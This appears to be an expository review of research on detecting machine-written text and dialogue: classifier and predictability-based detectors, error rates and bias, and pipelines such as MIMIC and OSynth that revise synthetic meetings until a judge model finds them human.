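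When the models received only a description of the user, BERT's accuracy was at least 85% on every platform. The researchers then tried to make the replies more human. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies as examples lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description made little difference. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier. The researchers also had each model write 20 candidate replies and used a random forest to choose the one it rated most likely to be human. This typically lowered BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but even on the best replies it was well above the 50% expected by chance. Overall, BERT could still identify 70–80% of replies correctly.

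Emotional tone was the most persistent difference. Calibration made hashtags and emoji less important to the random forest, but toxicity remained among the main features and became more important on X and Reddit. Empath still showed differences in positive emotion on X and Bluesky and in negative emotion on Reddit. Average word length became the most important feature on all three platforms. The models' words didn't necessarily get longer, since a feature can rise in the ranking because others have stopped being useful.

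The replies that were harder to detect were also less faithful to what the users had said. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning to the real reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20 with the best calibration, and to 0.19 when the random forest chose among 20 candidates. Choosing the candidate closest to the real reply raised the median to 0.36 but did not reliably make the text harder to detect. The two ways of choosing rarely picked the same candidate.

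Some of the detectability may come from the set-up. The researchers asked the models for one sentence, and word count was among the strongest features on Bluesky and Reddit. The human messages used to train BERT were also a random sample rather than replies to the same posts, so BERT may have learned some differences in topic. The random forest is more useful to an editor than BERT, but it describes thousands of replies at once. It can show that the replies are too mild on average, but not which ones should be angrier.

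### Detecting simulated customers early

In *SPADE*, Li, Yuan and Han (2024) applied classifiers to whole conversations. They started with 616 hotel-booking dialogues in which one person played the customer and another the booking service. They then used GPT-3.5 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to produce synthetic customers in four ways: paraphrasing the human customer's turns, writing a whole dialogue from a description of the customer's goal, having two models talk to each other, and writing only the customer's next reply.

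The researchers removed some easy giveaways. They masked hotel names and reference numbers. Where a synthetic customer talked to a synthetic booking service, they gave the human customers a synthetic service too, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the service's side of the conversation.

They tested seven detectors. Five used measurements of the customer's text, such as grammar errors, readability and sentiment. One was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and one used only word frequencies. Results are given as F1, which combines recall (the share of a class that a detector finds) with precision (how often it is right when it names that class), averaged here over humans and machines. A small neural network scored at least 0.99 on complete dialogues that models had written from a goal or with each other, 0.95 on paraphrased customers and 0.94 on single replies. Paraphrases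 may be harder to detect because the customer still does what the human customer did, so mostly the wording differs.

A company that wants to block automated customers can't wait for the conversation to end, so the researchers also tested RoBERTa on the first one to four customer turns:

| Synthetic customer | Training dialogues | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to another model | Complete only | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
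| Talked to another model | Complete and partial | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Written from a goal | Complete only | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Written from a goal | Complete and partial | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased from a human | Complete only | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased from a human | Complete and partial | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Training on partial dialogues helped most at the start of a dialogue, when the detector has little text to judge. In one case, RoBERTa mistook a simulated customer for a human after an opening message asking for help finding a particular guest house. Human customers opened with almost the same words.

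The detectors scored lower on other kinds of synthetic text. The neural network trained on goal-written dialogues scored 0.91 on conversations between two models but only 0.59 on paraphrases. The researchers also tested RoBERTa on two other customer-service collections, with synthetic dialogues by Gemini 1.5. After training on one kind of synthetic dialogue, it averaged 0.42 on both collections. Training on two kinds raised the averages to 0.61 and 0.54. After training on paraphrases alone, it scored 0.33, the score a detector gets on a balanced test by giving every dialogue the same label. An editor guided by such a classifier might remove patterns specific to one model and one prompt without making the dialogue more human.

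### Scores based on predictability

Other detectors need no labelled examples because they use a language model's predictions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted the actual text. Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a short reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text.

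But perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than typical human text, because a detector without the prompt assigns a low probability to capybaras and black holes appearing together.

Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, similar model. It calculates how unlikely the second model's predictions are under the first model at each point in the text, called the cross-perplexity. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. A strange subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes much less than perplexity alone. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as synthetic.

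Fast-DetectGPT (Bao, Zhao et al., 2023) compares each word with the alternatives at the same point. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model gives "Joe" a probability of 37% after "President", "Biden" 24% and "Donald" 11%. Fast-DetectGPT adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the text, subtracts the total expected if the model had generated each word, and divides by the standard deviation of that total. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0, because models generate likely words more consistently than people do.

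Both detectors need fairly little compute. Binoculars runs two models with 7 billion parameters each. Fast-DetectGPT took four minutes on a test that took its predecessor, DetectGPT, about 22 hours, mainly because DetectGPT has to score about a hundred altered versions of every text.

Dialogue is difficult for these methods because turns are short, and Binoculars is less accurate on shorter texts. Replies like "OK, thanks" are also predictable no matter who writes them. Even in longer turns, a predictability score is hard to turn into advice. A program could highlight the most predictable words, but replacing them with rarer ones would not give Priya a reason to object to the new launch date.

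### Critics that give reasons

Some people can give an editor much better advice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers $2 per article to judge whether a person or a model had written it, highlight the telling passages and explain their decision. Five readers who often used language models for writing were very accurate, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Four readers with little such experience did about as well as chance, but were nearly as confident as the frequent users.

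The experienced readers noticed overused words such as "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while OpenAI's o1-pro used "notes" and "explains" more often. The inexperienced readers often relied on the wrong cues. For example, they took any fancy word as a sign of a machine and expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than models. One of the five experienced readers also relied on a wrong cue, taking informality as a sign of human writing, and caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none after the model had humanized its writing.

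A language model is a cheaper critic than experienced readers. Russell and colleagues compiled the readers' explanations into a guide and gave it to GPT-4o. With the guide, the model caught 76.0% of machine-generated articles, up from 71.3%, but it still missed nearly all the humanized ones, as it had without the guide.

Conversations were harder still for older models. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge 500 transcripts of people questioning a partner who might be a human or a machine. It was right only 36.4% of the time, and it judged the most convincing GPT-4 persona to be human about twice as often as it did real people. Its accuracy rose to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in a row with its earlier verdicts in view, even without being told which were correct. Students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, compared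 with 64.8% for the people who had asked the questions.

Newer models are probably much better judges, but the reasons they give are not always the real ones, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-5. A critic's advice is therefore a suggestion to test. If Priya's objection makes the meeting more human, a separate detector or a reader who has not seen the advice should also rate the new version as more human.

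### Setting up the detector

A judge can read a synthetic conversation alone or next to a real one. MirrorBench includes both formats and uses 795 real conversations in which models rewrote the user's side. When a judge read one transcript and decided whether it seemed realistic, yes or no, the result depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes at least 96% of the time, while other judges did so about 80% of the time. A judge that approves almost everything flags little for an editor to fix. Hathidara and colleagues recommend using several judges, partly because a judge may favour models from its own family.

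Even when a judge sees a real conversation for comparison, its verdict depends on the question it is asked. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 played the user after reading either a full description of what the real user wanted or just a short topic. With only the topic, the judge more often picked the simulated user as the more human of the two (a win rate of 0.84 rather than 0.62), but when asked how closely the simulated user resembled the real one, it gave a slightly lower score (0.19 rather than 0.21). According to the researchers, the simulated user had drifted from what the real user wanted. The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4, which may have inflated both win rates.

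An invented meeting usually has no real counterpart, so pairs are more practical for testing a detector than for everyday editing. An editor can still give the detector a few transcripts of real meetings of the same kind, so that it doesn't have to rely on its built-in assumptions about how people talk.

A detector may be able to find surface cues in single turns, but it needs more of the conversation to find most discourse cues. SPADE's detectors were also less accurate on single replies than on most complete dialogues. But an editor can't tell where to start from a verdict on the whole conversation. Numbering the turns and prompting the detector to read them all before listing the problematic ones gives the detector context and the editor specific turns to fix.

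A language model can give a score as well as reasons. *CrisisFake* (2026), which tests detectors on social media posts about disasters, computes the score from the probabilities a model assigns to the answers "HUMAN" and "AI". If these are 0.2 and 0.6, the synthetic score is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. An editor can use the score to compare drafts and the reasons to decide what to change. Ideally the score and the reasons come from different detectors, because an editor who follows one detector's advice will probably lower that detector's synthetic score whether or not the text has improved.

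Finally, the detector should not see differences that the editor isn't meant to fix. SPADE masked hotel names for this reason. Seshadri and colleagues replaced customers' names with codes and gave human and simulated customers the same opening line, and Russell and colleagues matched articles by title and approximate length. *CrisisFake* uses a weaker method, a prompt that tells the model not to treat spelling errors, emoji or polished writing as evidence of either source. This may prevent some crude mistakes, but in a project meant to restore natural typos, it could also make the detector ignore the cue the editor is meant to fix.

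## Measuring a detector's errors

Accuracy, the share of texts that a detector classifies correctly, depends on how many of the texts are synthetic. If bots write 1% of a company's customer chats, a program that calls every chat human is 99% accurate and catches no bots. AUROC avoids this problem, but it gives equal weight to every pair of one human and one synthetic text. The human texts that matter most are the few with the highest scores, because the detector falsely flags them.

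A more useful measure is the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate, such as 1% or 5%. It can rank detectors differently from AUROC. When Perrone and Romano tested text that models had written directly, Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983), but Binoculars caught more of the texts at a 1% false-positive rate (93.5% against 91.2%).

Users have to set the threshold before they know which texts are synthetic, so a fair test does the same. *AEyeDE* (2026), which presents another detector, chose thresholds on one set of labelled texts and kept them fixed for the final test. Doing this well requires many human texts. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 human texts, so an error-free result on 50 is very weak evidence of a low false-positive rate.

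### A test on matched texts

Wang and colleagues compared five detectors on 92 human-written passages from US federal agencies. A model rewrote each passage in a typical AI style, and then each of the four released versions of an open humanizer rewrote every AI draft, producing 368 rewrites. The human and machine texts therefore covered the same content, though the machine texts were somewhat longer.

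One of the detectors, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer to a question. The researchers simply asked it whether a human or an AI had produced the text. The others were Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to detect GPT-2, and RADAR, a classifier trained to resist paraphrasing. The last two columns show how many texts each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate:

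| Detector | AUROC, drafts | AUROC, rewrites | Drafts caught | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 72.8% | 56.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 | 7.6% | 20.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.435 | 0.661 | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 | 4.3% | 5.2% |

AUROC can be misleading. At this threshold, RADAR flagged AI drafts about as often as human originals, even though its AUROC of 0.717 on the drafts suggests a moderately useful detector. On rewrites, RADAR and Binoculars had nearly the same AUROC as the RoBERTa classifier but caught less than half as many.

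Jev did far better than the others, but these figures probably overstate how well all five detectors work. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on the same 92 human texts they used for the test, which a real user could not do. Without labelled texts, a user would probably have flagged every text that Jev gave a probability above 0.5. At that threshold, Jev caught 80% of the rewrites but also mislabelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

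The drafts were also unusual because the prompt asked for stereotyped AI prose, with hedges, abstract nouns, sentences of similar length and openings such as "Furthermore". This may have made the drafts easier for Jev to recognise and contributed to the poor results of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. On the 38 passages from 2026, whose drafts came from newer models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT tended to rate the human originals as more synthetic than the drafts (AUROC 0.37 and 0.39). Wang and colleagues do not know why. In a small pilot with commercial humanizers and no matched human texts, Jev did no better than Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT.

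### What a flag means

A false-positive rate of 5% does not mean that 95% of flagged texts are synthetic. That share also depends on the base rate, the proportion of synthetic texts among all the texts checked:

share of flags that are correct = (base rate × true-positive rate) / (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose Jev checks 1,000 texts, catching 56.5% of the synthetic ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the human ones:

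| Base rate | Synthetic texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 282.5 | 25 | 92% | 76% |
| 10% | 56.5 | 45 | 56% | 91% |
| 1% | 5.65 | 49.5 | 10% | 95% |

As synthetic texts become rarer, the detector's accuracy rises, but a larger share of the texts it flags are human-written. When 1% of texts are synthetic, about nine out of ten flagged texts are human-written.

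A better true-positive rate helps little. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. At a base rate of 1%, only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written. Reducing false positives helps much more. If Jev kept its true-positive rate of 56.5% but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of human texts, about 53% of its flags would be correct at the same base rate.

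People who screen real conversations for bots therefore need a very low false-positive rate. People who edit synthetic conversations know that every text is synthetic, but they have the same problem with individual turns. If only 3 of a meeting's 30 turns need fixing, the base rate is 10%, and nearly half of the turns flagged by a detector that performs like Jev on single turns would not need fixing.

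### False signals

A detector can also score well by picking up differences unrelated to how people and models write. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific texts for testing detectors. They trained a simple classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length and punctuation rate, but not on the words themselves. On three collections of abstracts, it achieved F1 scores of 0.951 to 0.997, while the best of three ordinary detectors reached 0.868.

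Most of the difference came from line breaks. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, typically every 76 characters, while the models' abstracts were mostly unbroken blocks. In one collection, checking for a double space alone classified 99% of the abstracts correctly.

RoBERTa, when trained on these abstracts, relied on the formatting difference. It scored at least 0.995 on abstracts from the same collection, but only 0.333 on four collections without that difference, the same score it would get by giving every text the same label. When the researchers standardised the formatting before training, its average on those four collections rose to 0.652. DeBERTa, a similar model, scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the original abstracts because it discards line breaks and extra spaces before processing a text. Comparing the two models on the original abstracts would therefore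 have favoured RoBERTa for a reason unrelated to AI writing.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested finished detectors by giving machine-written abstracts the line breaks and punctuation style of the human ones without changing a word. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the machine style. One public detector, released in 2023 to recognise ChatGPT's answers, switched its label to human on 42–58% of the abstracts it had previously caught, net of the changes caused by the control. RADAR's scores hardly changed.

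The same test would work for dialogue. If real transcripts use labels like "Speaker 3" and synthetic ones use names like Dana and Priya, a tester can swap the labels and see whether the scores change. Length needs a similar check. In two of the ten scientific collections, length alone gave an AUROC of about 0.78, while in several others it was close to chance. Cutting all transcripts to the same number of turns removes most of this signal, though it can also remove the tidy endings that a detector should pick up.

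Some superficial differences are real cues. In three other collections, machine-written abstracts differed from human ones in average word length despite having the same formatting. An editor could reasonably change the models' choice of words, but copying the line breaks would only help fool a badly trained detector.

### New settings and short messages

A threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, ran the Binoculars detector on the customer's side of hotel-booking conversations. Its F1 score was 0.536 with the default threshold and 0.827 with a threshold tuned on other conversations from the same collection. The tuned threshold required stronger evidence to label a customer synthetic, so the default had probably flagged too many real customers. On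 a collection of travel conversations, however, the default worked almost as well as the tuned threshold.

False-positive rates can rise in the same way outside the laboratory. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set thresholds to give 1% false positives on standard human texts, but found higher rates on web pages from before the release of GPT-3.5. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector.

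Detectors can make even more errors in a new language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh. Methods based on predictability had false-positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4% after the researchers set thresholds on Kazakh texts, but they missed much of the machine text. A simple model using 23 features, such as the spread of sentence lengths, caught 78.8% of the machine text at a false-positive rate of 2.2%. The researchers trained this model on Kazakh examples, so its success mainly supports training detectors on the kind of text they will check.

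The federal passages had at least 80 words and Perrone and Romano's human texts at least 150, so neither test provides much evidence about short chat messages. In SPADE, RoBERTa did poorly on customers' first messages after training only on complete conversations. Li and colleagues also tested a logistic regression, which scored 0.91 on the first messages of customers who had talked to another model, compared with RoBERTa's 0.71. But RoBERTa was better after four messages, so the best detector for whole conversations may be a poor choice for their first turns.

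Checking every turn separately also makes a false alarm more likely in each conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 26% of human conversations with 30 turns. At 5% per turn, it will do so in 79% of them. A tester should therefore measure false positives per conversation as well as per turn.

### A benchmark with levels of difficulty

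*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) addresses two of these problems: unstable error rates and tests that are too easy. Its benchmark, SHIELD, contains 87,500 human texts of seven kinds, from news to product reviews, and 612,500 versions rephrased by seven open-weight models.

SHIELD replaces AUROC with a weighted version in which low false-positive rates count more. The weight halves with every 5 percentage points, so performance at a false-positive rate of 10% counts a quarter as much as performance near zero. SHIELD also measures how stable a detector is across different kinds of text. For each kind, it finds the threshold that best separates human from machine text and records the false-positive rate there. The stability score is 2^(−10σ), where σ is the standard deviation of these rates. It is 1 when the rates are all the same and 0.5 when σ is 10 percentage points.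 The final score is the weighted AUROC multiplied by the stability score, so a detector has to do well on both to score highly.

This can change a comparison considerably. On texts rephrased by the model Qwen-7B, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.917 and Binoculars 0.855. Their weighted scores were much further apart, at 0.762 and 0.352, as were their stability scores, at 0.812 and 0.425. Their final scores were therefore 0.62 and 0.15.

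A weakness of the stability score is that it uses the best threshold for each kind of text, which the researchers can find only because they know the correct labels. The score does not directly measure how much the false-positive rate varies across kinds of text at one fixed threshold, which a user with a fixed threshold would want to know.

SHIELD also makes its machine texts progressively harder to detect. One method, random replacement, swaps 10% to 100% of the words, excluding common function words, for alternatives suggested by a language model. Another targets words typical of AI and prefers replacements typical of people, and a third repeats this for up to 40 rounds. Averaged over texts from four models, even random replacement lowered the final score of Binoculars by 41% and that of Fast-DetectGPT by 62%. The scores of four simpler predictability measures fell by at least 92%, while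 RADAR's rose.

The steps show how much editing a detector can handle, which a single pass-or-fail test cannot show. But the hardest levels may be unrealistic, because a text with most of its content words replaced may no longer have the same meaning. The edits also change only individual words. A comparable benchmark for dialogue could restore human behaviour in steps, first by changing the wording, then by adding an objection, and finally by leaving a topic unresolved.

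### Texts with two authors

People often write with a model's help, but most tests treat each text as either human or synthetic. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people to write essays and other texts, mostly with a model's help, and recorded every edit and prompt. Their collection, AITDNA, has more than 350 texts and shows where each word came from.

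Even with this record, the correct label depends on a definition. A text with 30% machine-written words counts as synthetic if the threshold is 25%, but as human if it is 50%. A detector can also label each sentence separately, or flag only sentences where the writer used the model in a forbidden way. Dycke and colleagues found that detectors often work well for one definition and poorly for others, so a tester has to choose the definition first.

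Human texts that a model has rewritten are especially hard to detect. In Perrone and Romano's test, Binoculars caught 93.5% of the texts that models had written directly, but only 15.1% of the human texts that models had rewritten. It still caught 83.0% when a model rewrote its own text, so rewriting does not by itself hide the source. But the models changed the human texts more than their own, which may explain part of the difference. A detector that does well on invented meetings could similarly miss a real meeting that a model has reworded.

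Counting mixed-authorship labels as AI use can also increase false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely gave an "AI" label to essays from before ChatGPT. But when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted as AI use, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

### Who gets falsely accused

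An average false-positive rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays non-native speakers wrote for an English test, but almost none by American eighth-graders. Detectors flagged fewer of the non-native speakers' essays after ChatGPT improved the vocabulary, so using AI could have helped these writers avoid a false accusation.

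Those two groups also differed in age and in what they wrote about. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions of the same manuscripts that professional editors had corrected. The study covered 135,389 such pairs and 13 detectors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability score. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. For MAGE, a trained classifier, editing lowered the rate from 16.7% to 7.6%.

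The study therefore shows that human editing can make one detector flag more manuscripts and another flag fewer. It doesn't show how much more often detectors wrongly flag non-native writers than native speakers, because it included no manuscripts by native speakers. The study also ran the detectors at their standard settings, so a detector that flagged every human manuscript probably had an unsuitable threshold. A detector that flagged none may also miss most AI text. Wang and colleagues found that the official Binoculars threshold flagged almost no AI text in their development data.

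Smaller differences can also matter when a detector checks many people's writing. For *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026), Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, so the researchers cut every post to 300 words and repeated the test, which gave rates of 1.7% and 1.2%. Forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and newer detectors may behave differently.

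*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) attempted a broader check, covering 41 groups defined by characteristics such as age, dialect and topic. Desklib, the most consistent of the four detectors tested, had a recall of 0.35 on Standard American English, 0.26 on Singaporean English and 0.20 on African American Vernacular English. These figures are hard to interpret because Basu and colleagues say they scored only human texts, yet they report precision values other than 0 and 1, which would then be impossible. The results are a reason to test dialects separately, but not a reliable estimate of the bias.

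The same bias can distort the data in a detector-revision loop, even though nobody is accused of anything. If a cue detector treats formal or repetitive speech as synthetic, the editor will remove it from every simulated speaker, including those meant to represent people who really talk that way. The resulting corpus might look more human on average but represent fewer kinds of people.

### Testing a cue detector

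A cue detector needs to locate the synthetic cues as well as classify the whole text correctly. If it labeled Dana's meeting synthetic only because of Tom's praise, the editor would fix the wrong turn.

Nobody has a definitive list of the passages that make a text seem synthetic, which makes a detector's errors hard to measure. Yuan and colleagues faced this problem with EMMM, which highlights words and actions in a customer's messages, such as asking for recommendations, and explains in plain English why they suggest a machine. To check the words it listed as typical of people or machines, they measured how much the detector's predictions changed when they altered those words. This tests whether an explanation describes the detector, but not whether the detector is right about how people talk.

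They also showed 13 people four examples each. In 69% of the 52 responses, people preferred EMMM's explanations to a list of words and actions with numerical scores. This is useful evidence about readability, but people can prefer an explanation that is wrong. Yuan and colleagues describe EMMM as the first system to explain a detector's verdicts on conversations to non-experts, so there is still little evidence about such explanations.

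Researchers can test a detector by planting cues in real conversations. Suppose a researcher takes a human meeting with 30 turns and has a model rewrite three of them so that the speakers agree too quickly. If the detector flags five turns, including two of the three, it has found 67% of the planted cues, and 40% of its flags are correct. Running it on unaltered human meetings shows how often it flags normal conversation. The researcher should also have the model rephrase a few other turns without changing what the speakers do, so that the detector can't succeed just by recognising the model's wording.

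Planted cues cover only the problems the researcher has thought of, so a second test should use ordinary synthetic conversations. An editor revises the flagged turns in one copy of each conversation and the same number of randomly chosen turns in another. Judges then choose the more human copy without knowing which is which. If they show no preference for the first copy, the detector's choice of passages was no better than chance, even if its explanations were convincing.

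## Revising dialogue in a loop of detection and rewriting

Two groups that produce synthetic meetings have published their editing procedures in enough detail to follow step by step. Kirstein and colleagues built MIMIC, which wrote the 800 meetings of the FAME corpus. Porada and colleagues at the note-taking company Otter.ai built OSynth, a corpus of 2,126 meetings with 570 hours of synthetic audio. In both procedures, a model criticises a draft and a model then rewrites it. MIMIC uses the same model to write and criticise the draft, with no real meeting for comparison, whereas OSynth uses a critic from a different company and gives it a real transcript. Safety evaluators use related loops on staged tests.

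### How MIMIC writes and edits a meeting

MIMIC borrows its stages from film production. GPT-4o first summarises a Wikipedia article as if people had discussed it in a meeting. It then invents the participants and gives each one a job, a perspective, a speaking style and favourite filler words. It also assigns them social roles from a list of 22, which includes the harmonizer, who calms tensions, and the blocker, who opposes ideas without offering alternatives. The instructions require at least one participant who causes conflict. Finally, GPT-4o expands the summary into an outline with several scenes.

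Each participant is a separate copy of the model with its own memory. It sees its profile, the relevant parts of the article, a summary of earlier scenes and the conversation so far. It writes one turn of one to three sentences, chooses the next speaker, and can call a vote to end the scene. A model with a "director" prompt then compares the scene with the summary and can request up to three new versions. After that, each scene has a 25% chance of a disruption, such as a ringing phone.

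In the last stage, editing, GPT-4o is first prompted to cut repetition, reduce "excessive affirmations" and add hesitations and unfinished sentences. The detector-revision loop follows, with one prompt for a critique of the passages that don't seem human and another for GPT-4o to revise them while keeping the original intent. As published, the loop runs only once, so the detector never checks the revised scene.

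Kirstein and colleagues name uniformly polite turns and unrealistic consensus as cues that this step should remove, if necessary by adding small disagreements. But their detector prompt mentions neither. They prompt GPT-4o to find passages that are unnatural, too formal, repetitive or "lacking in authenticity", so it flags quick agreement only if it classifies the passage under one of these descriptions. Some of the other instructions may work against the goal. The editor has to make sure that every question is answered, although people in real meetings often leave questions open. The editor must also keep the intent of every turn, which makes it hard to have a supporter object.

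### One scene before and after editing

Kirstein and colleagues print one scene from a meeting about pandemics at several stages. In it, a virologist, an epidemiologist, a sociologist and a policy maker discuss two programmes. The vaccine coalition CEPI's programme aims to develop vaccines within 100 days, and the US research institute NIAID's programme covers diagnostics and treatments.

In the first draft, the policy maker makes the same two-sentence speech twice, word for word. The director correctly points out the repetition, but wrongly says the scene leaves out the NIAID plan's focus on diagnostics and therapies, which the virologist mentions in the first turn.

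The table compares this draft with the version that went into editing and the final one. Turns that open with "Absolutely", "Indeed", "Agreed" or "Right" count as assent.

| Version | Turns | Turns that open with assent | "Um" or "you know" | Turns that oppose a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Before editing, with the phone call | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After editing | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

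Editing raised the share of turns that open with assent from 30% to 36%, even though the editor had instructions to reduce affirmations. "Right" can be filler, but the count still rises from 2 to 3 without it. One short scene can't show that editing usually has this effect, but it shows that the targeted cue can survive the whole procedure. The closest thing to an objection is the sociologist's worry that misinformation will make people resist, to which the policy maker answers "Indeed!" and promises strategies against it.

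The edit fixed an obvious mistake. Before editing, the virologist apologises for the ringing phone and then answers their own apology with "No problem at all!" In the final version, the policy maker gives the reassurance. The editor also cut some of the repetition and gave the sociologist a direct question, "How do we tackle it?" But the editor missed a related mistake. In both versions, the virologist resumes with "as I was saying" without having spoken since the first turn, and never finishes the thought.

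Two other changes are more doubtful. The editor deleted the only "um" and the only "you know", although it was supposed to add hesitations. It also had the epidemiologist claim that regions with better diagnostics managed outbreaks better last flu season. People do cite recent experience in meetings, but neither the earlier versions nor the meeting's summary contains this claim, so GPT-4o may have made it up.

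### How much the editing contributes

To find out how much the editing stage contributes, Kirstein and colleagues reviewed 75 transcripts and their edit logs, 25 each from GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model. Only 1 of the 25 GPT-4o transcripts needed major edits to hide synthetic traits, compared with 2 of 25 for each of the other models. Most of the remaining changes were small, such as replacing a word or removing a repeated transition. Kirstein and colleagues conclude that the earlier stages produce coherent discussions and that editing mainly polishes them.

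The same numbers could also mean that the critic flags too few cues, since the audit measures how much the loop changed but not how many cues it missed.

The paper has no controlled test comparing edited and unedited versions of the same drafts. Raters gave the English FAME meetings a median of 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, the same as a collection of real meetings, while meetings written by a single GPT-4o scored 3. That comparison favours MIMIC as a whole, but the single model also lacked separate participants, private memories and a director, any of which could explain the difference. The full procedure costs $7.63 and takes about 30 minutes per meeting, compared with $0.22 and 3 minutes for the single model.

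After editing, 57 of the 800 meetings (7%) still had overused phrases such as "This sounds great, but..." or an overly cordial tone that revealed their synthetic origin. The true number may well be higher. Human raters assessed 60 FAME meetings, and Kirstein and colleagues used GPT-4o to extend the ratings to the whole corpus. If the 57 cases come partly from those automatic ratings, GPT-4o was again rating text it had generated.

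GPT-4o also had trouble playing the blocker, the role that matters most for disagreement. Kirstein and colleagues gave it 50 participant profiles and had it answer a questionnaire about team roles in character. Its answers fitted the assigned behaviour for 48 of them. The blocker was the notable exception, partly avoided because GPT-4o tends to use supportive language. Even a low failure rate matters here, because a meeting may have only one participant whose role is to object. Editing may not solve this problem, because the same model has to write the missing objection.

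### OSynth's adversarial judge

In OSynth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first invents whole companies, with staff, projects and emails, and drafts their meetings. The same model then restructures each meeting, using an excerpt from AMI, a collection of recorded design meetings, as a guide to style. The new version must include a subject that is raised and dropped, a digression of several turns from the main topic, and an ending that trails off. The model may split, merge or reorder turns, but may not add speakers or discard key decisions.

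Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compares part of the result with a different AMI excerpt and decides which one is synthetic. If it chooses correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 uses Gemini's reasons to revise the meeting, and Gemini judges again. The loop ends when Gemini chooses wrongly or after five rounds.

Porada and colleagues took care to remove easy clues. They replaced names with labels such as "Speaker 1", matched the two excerpts in length and randomised their order. They also told Gemini to ignore stutters, broken-off words and transcription errors, because a separate step adds hesitations later. Gemini therefore looks only for discourse cues. These are the eight it considers, with invented examples from a meeting like Dana's:

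| Structural tell | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean narrative arc | The group hears a proposal, discusses it and decides |
| No dropped threads | Every question gets an answer |
| Recap of action items | Dana lists who will do what |
| Interruptions that cost nothing | Tom loses his connection but misses nothing |
| Stock interruptions | "You're on mute, Tom" |
| Expository dialogue | Tom explains Dana's own project to her |
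| Clean speaker roles | Only Priya ever mentions customers |
| Clean ending | Dana thanks everyone for a productive discussion |

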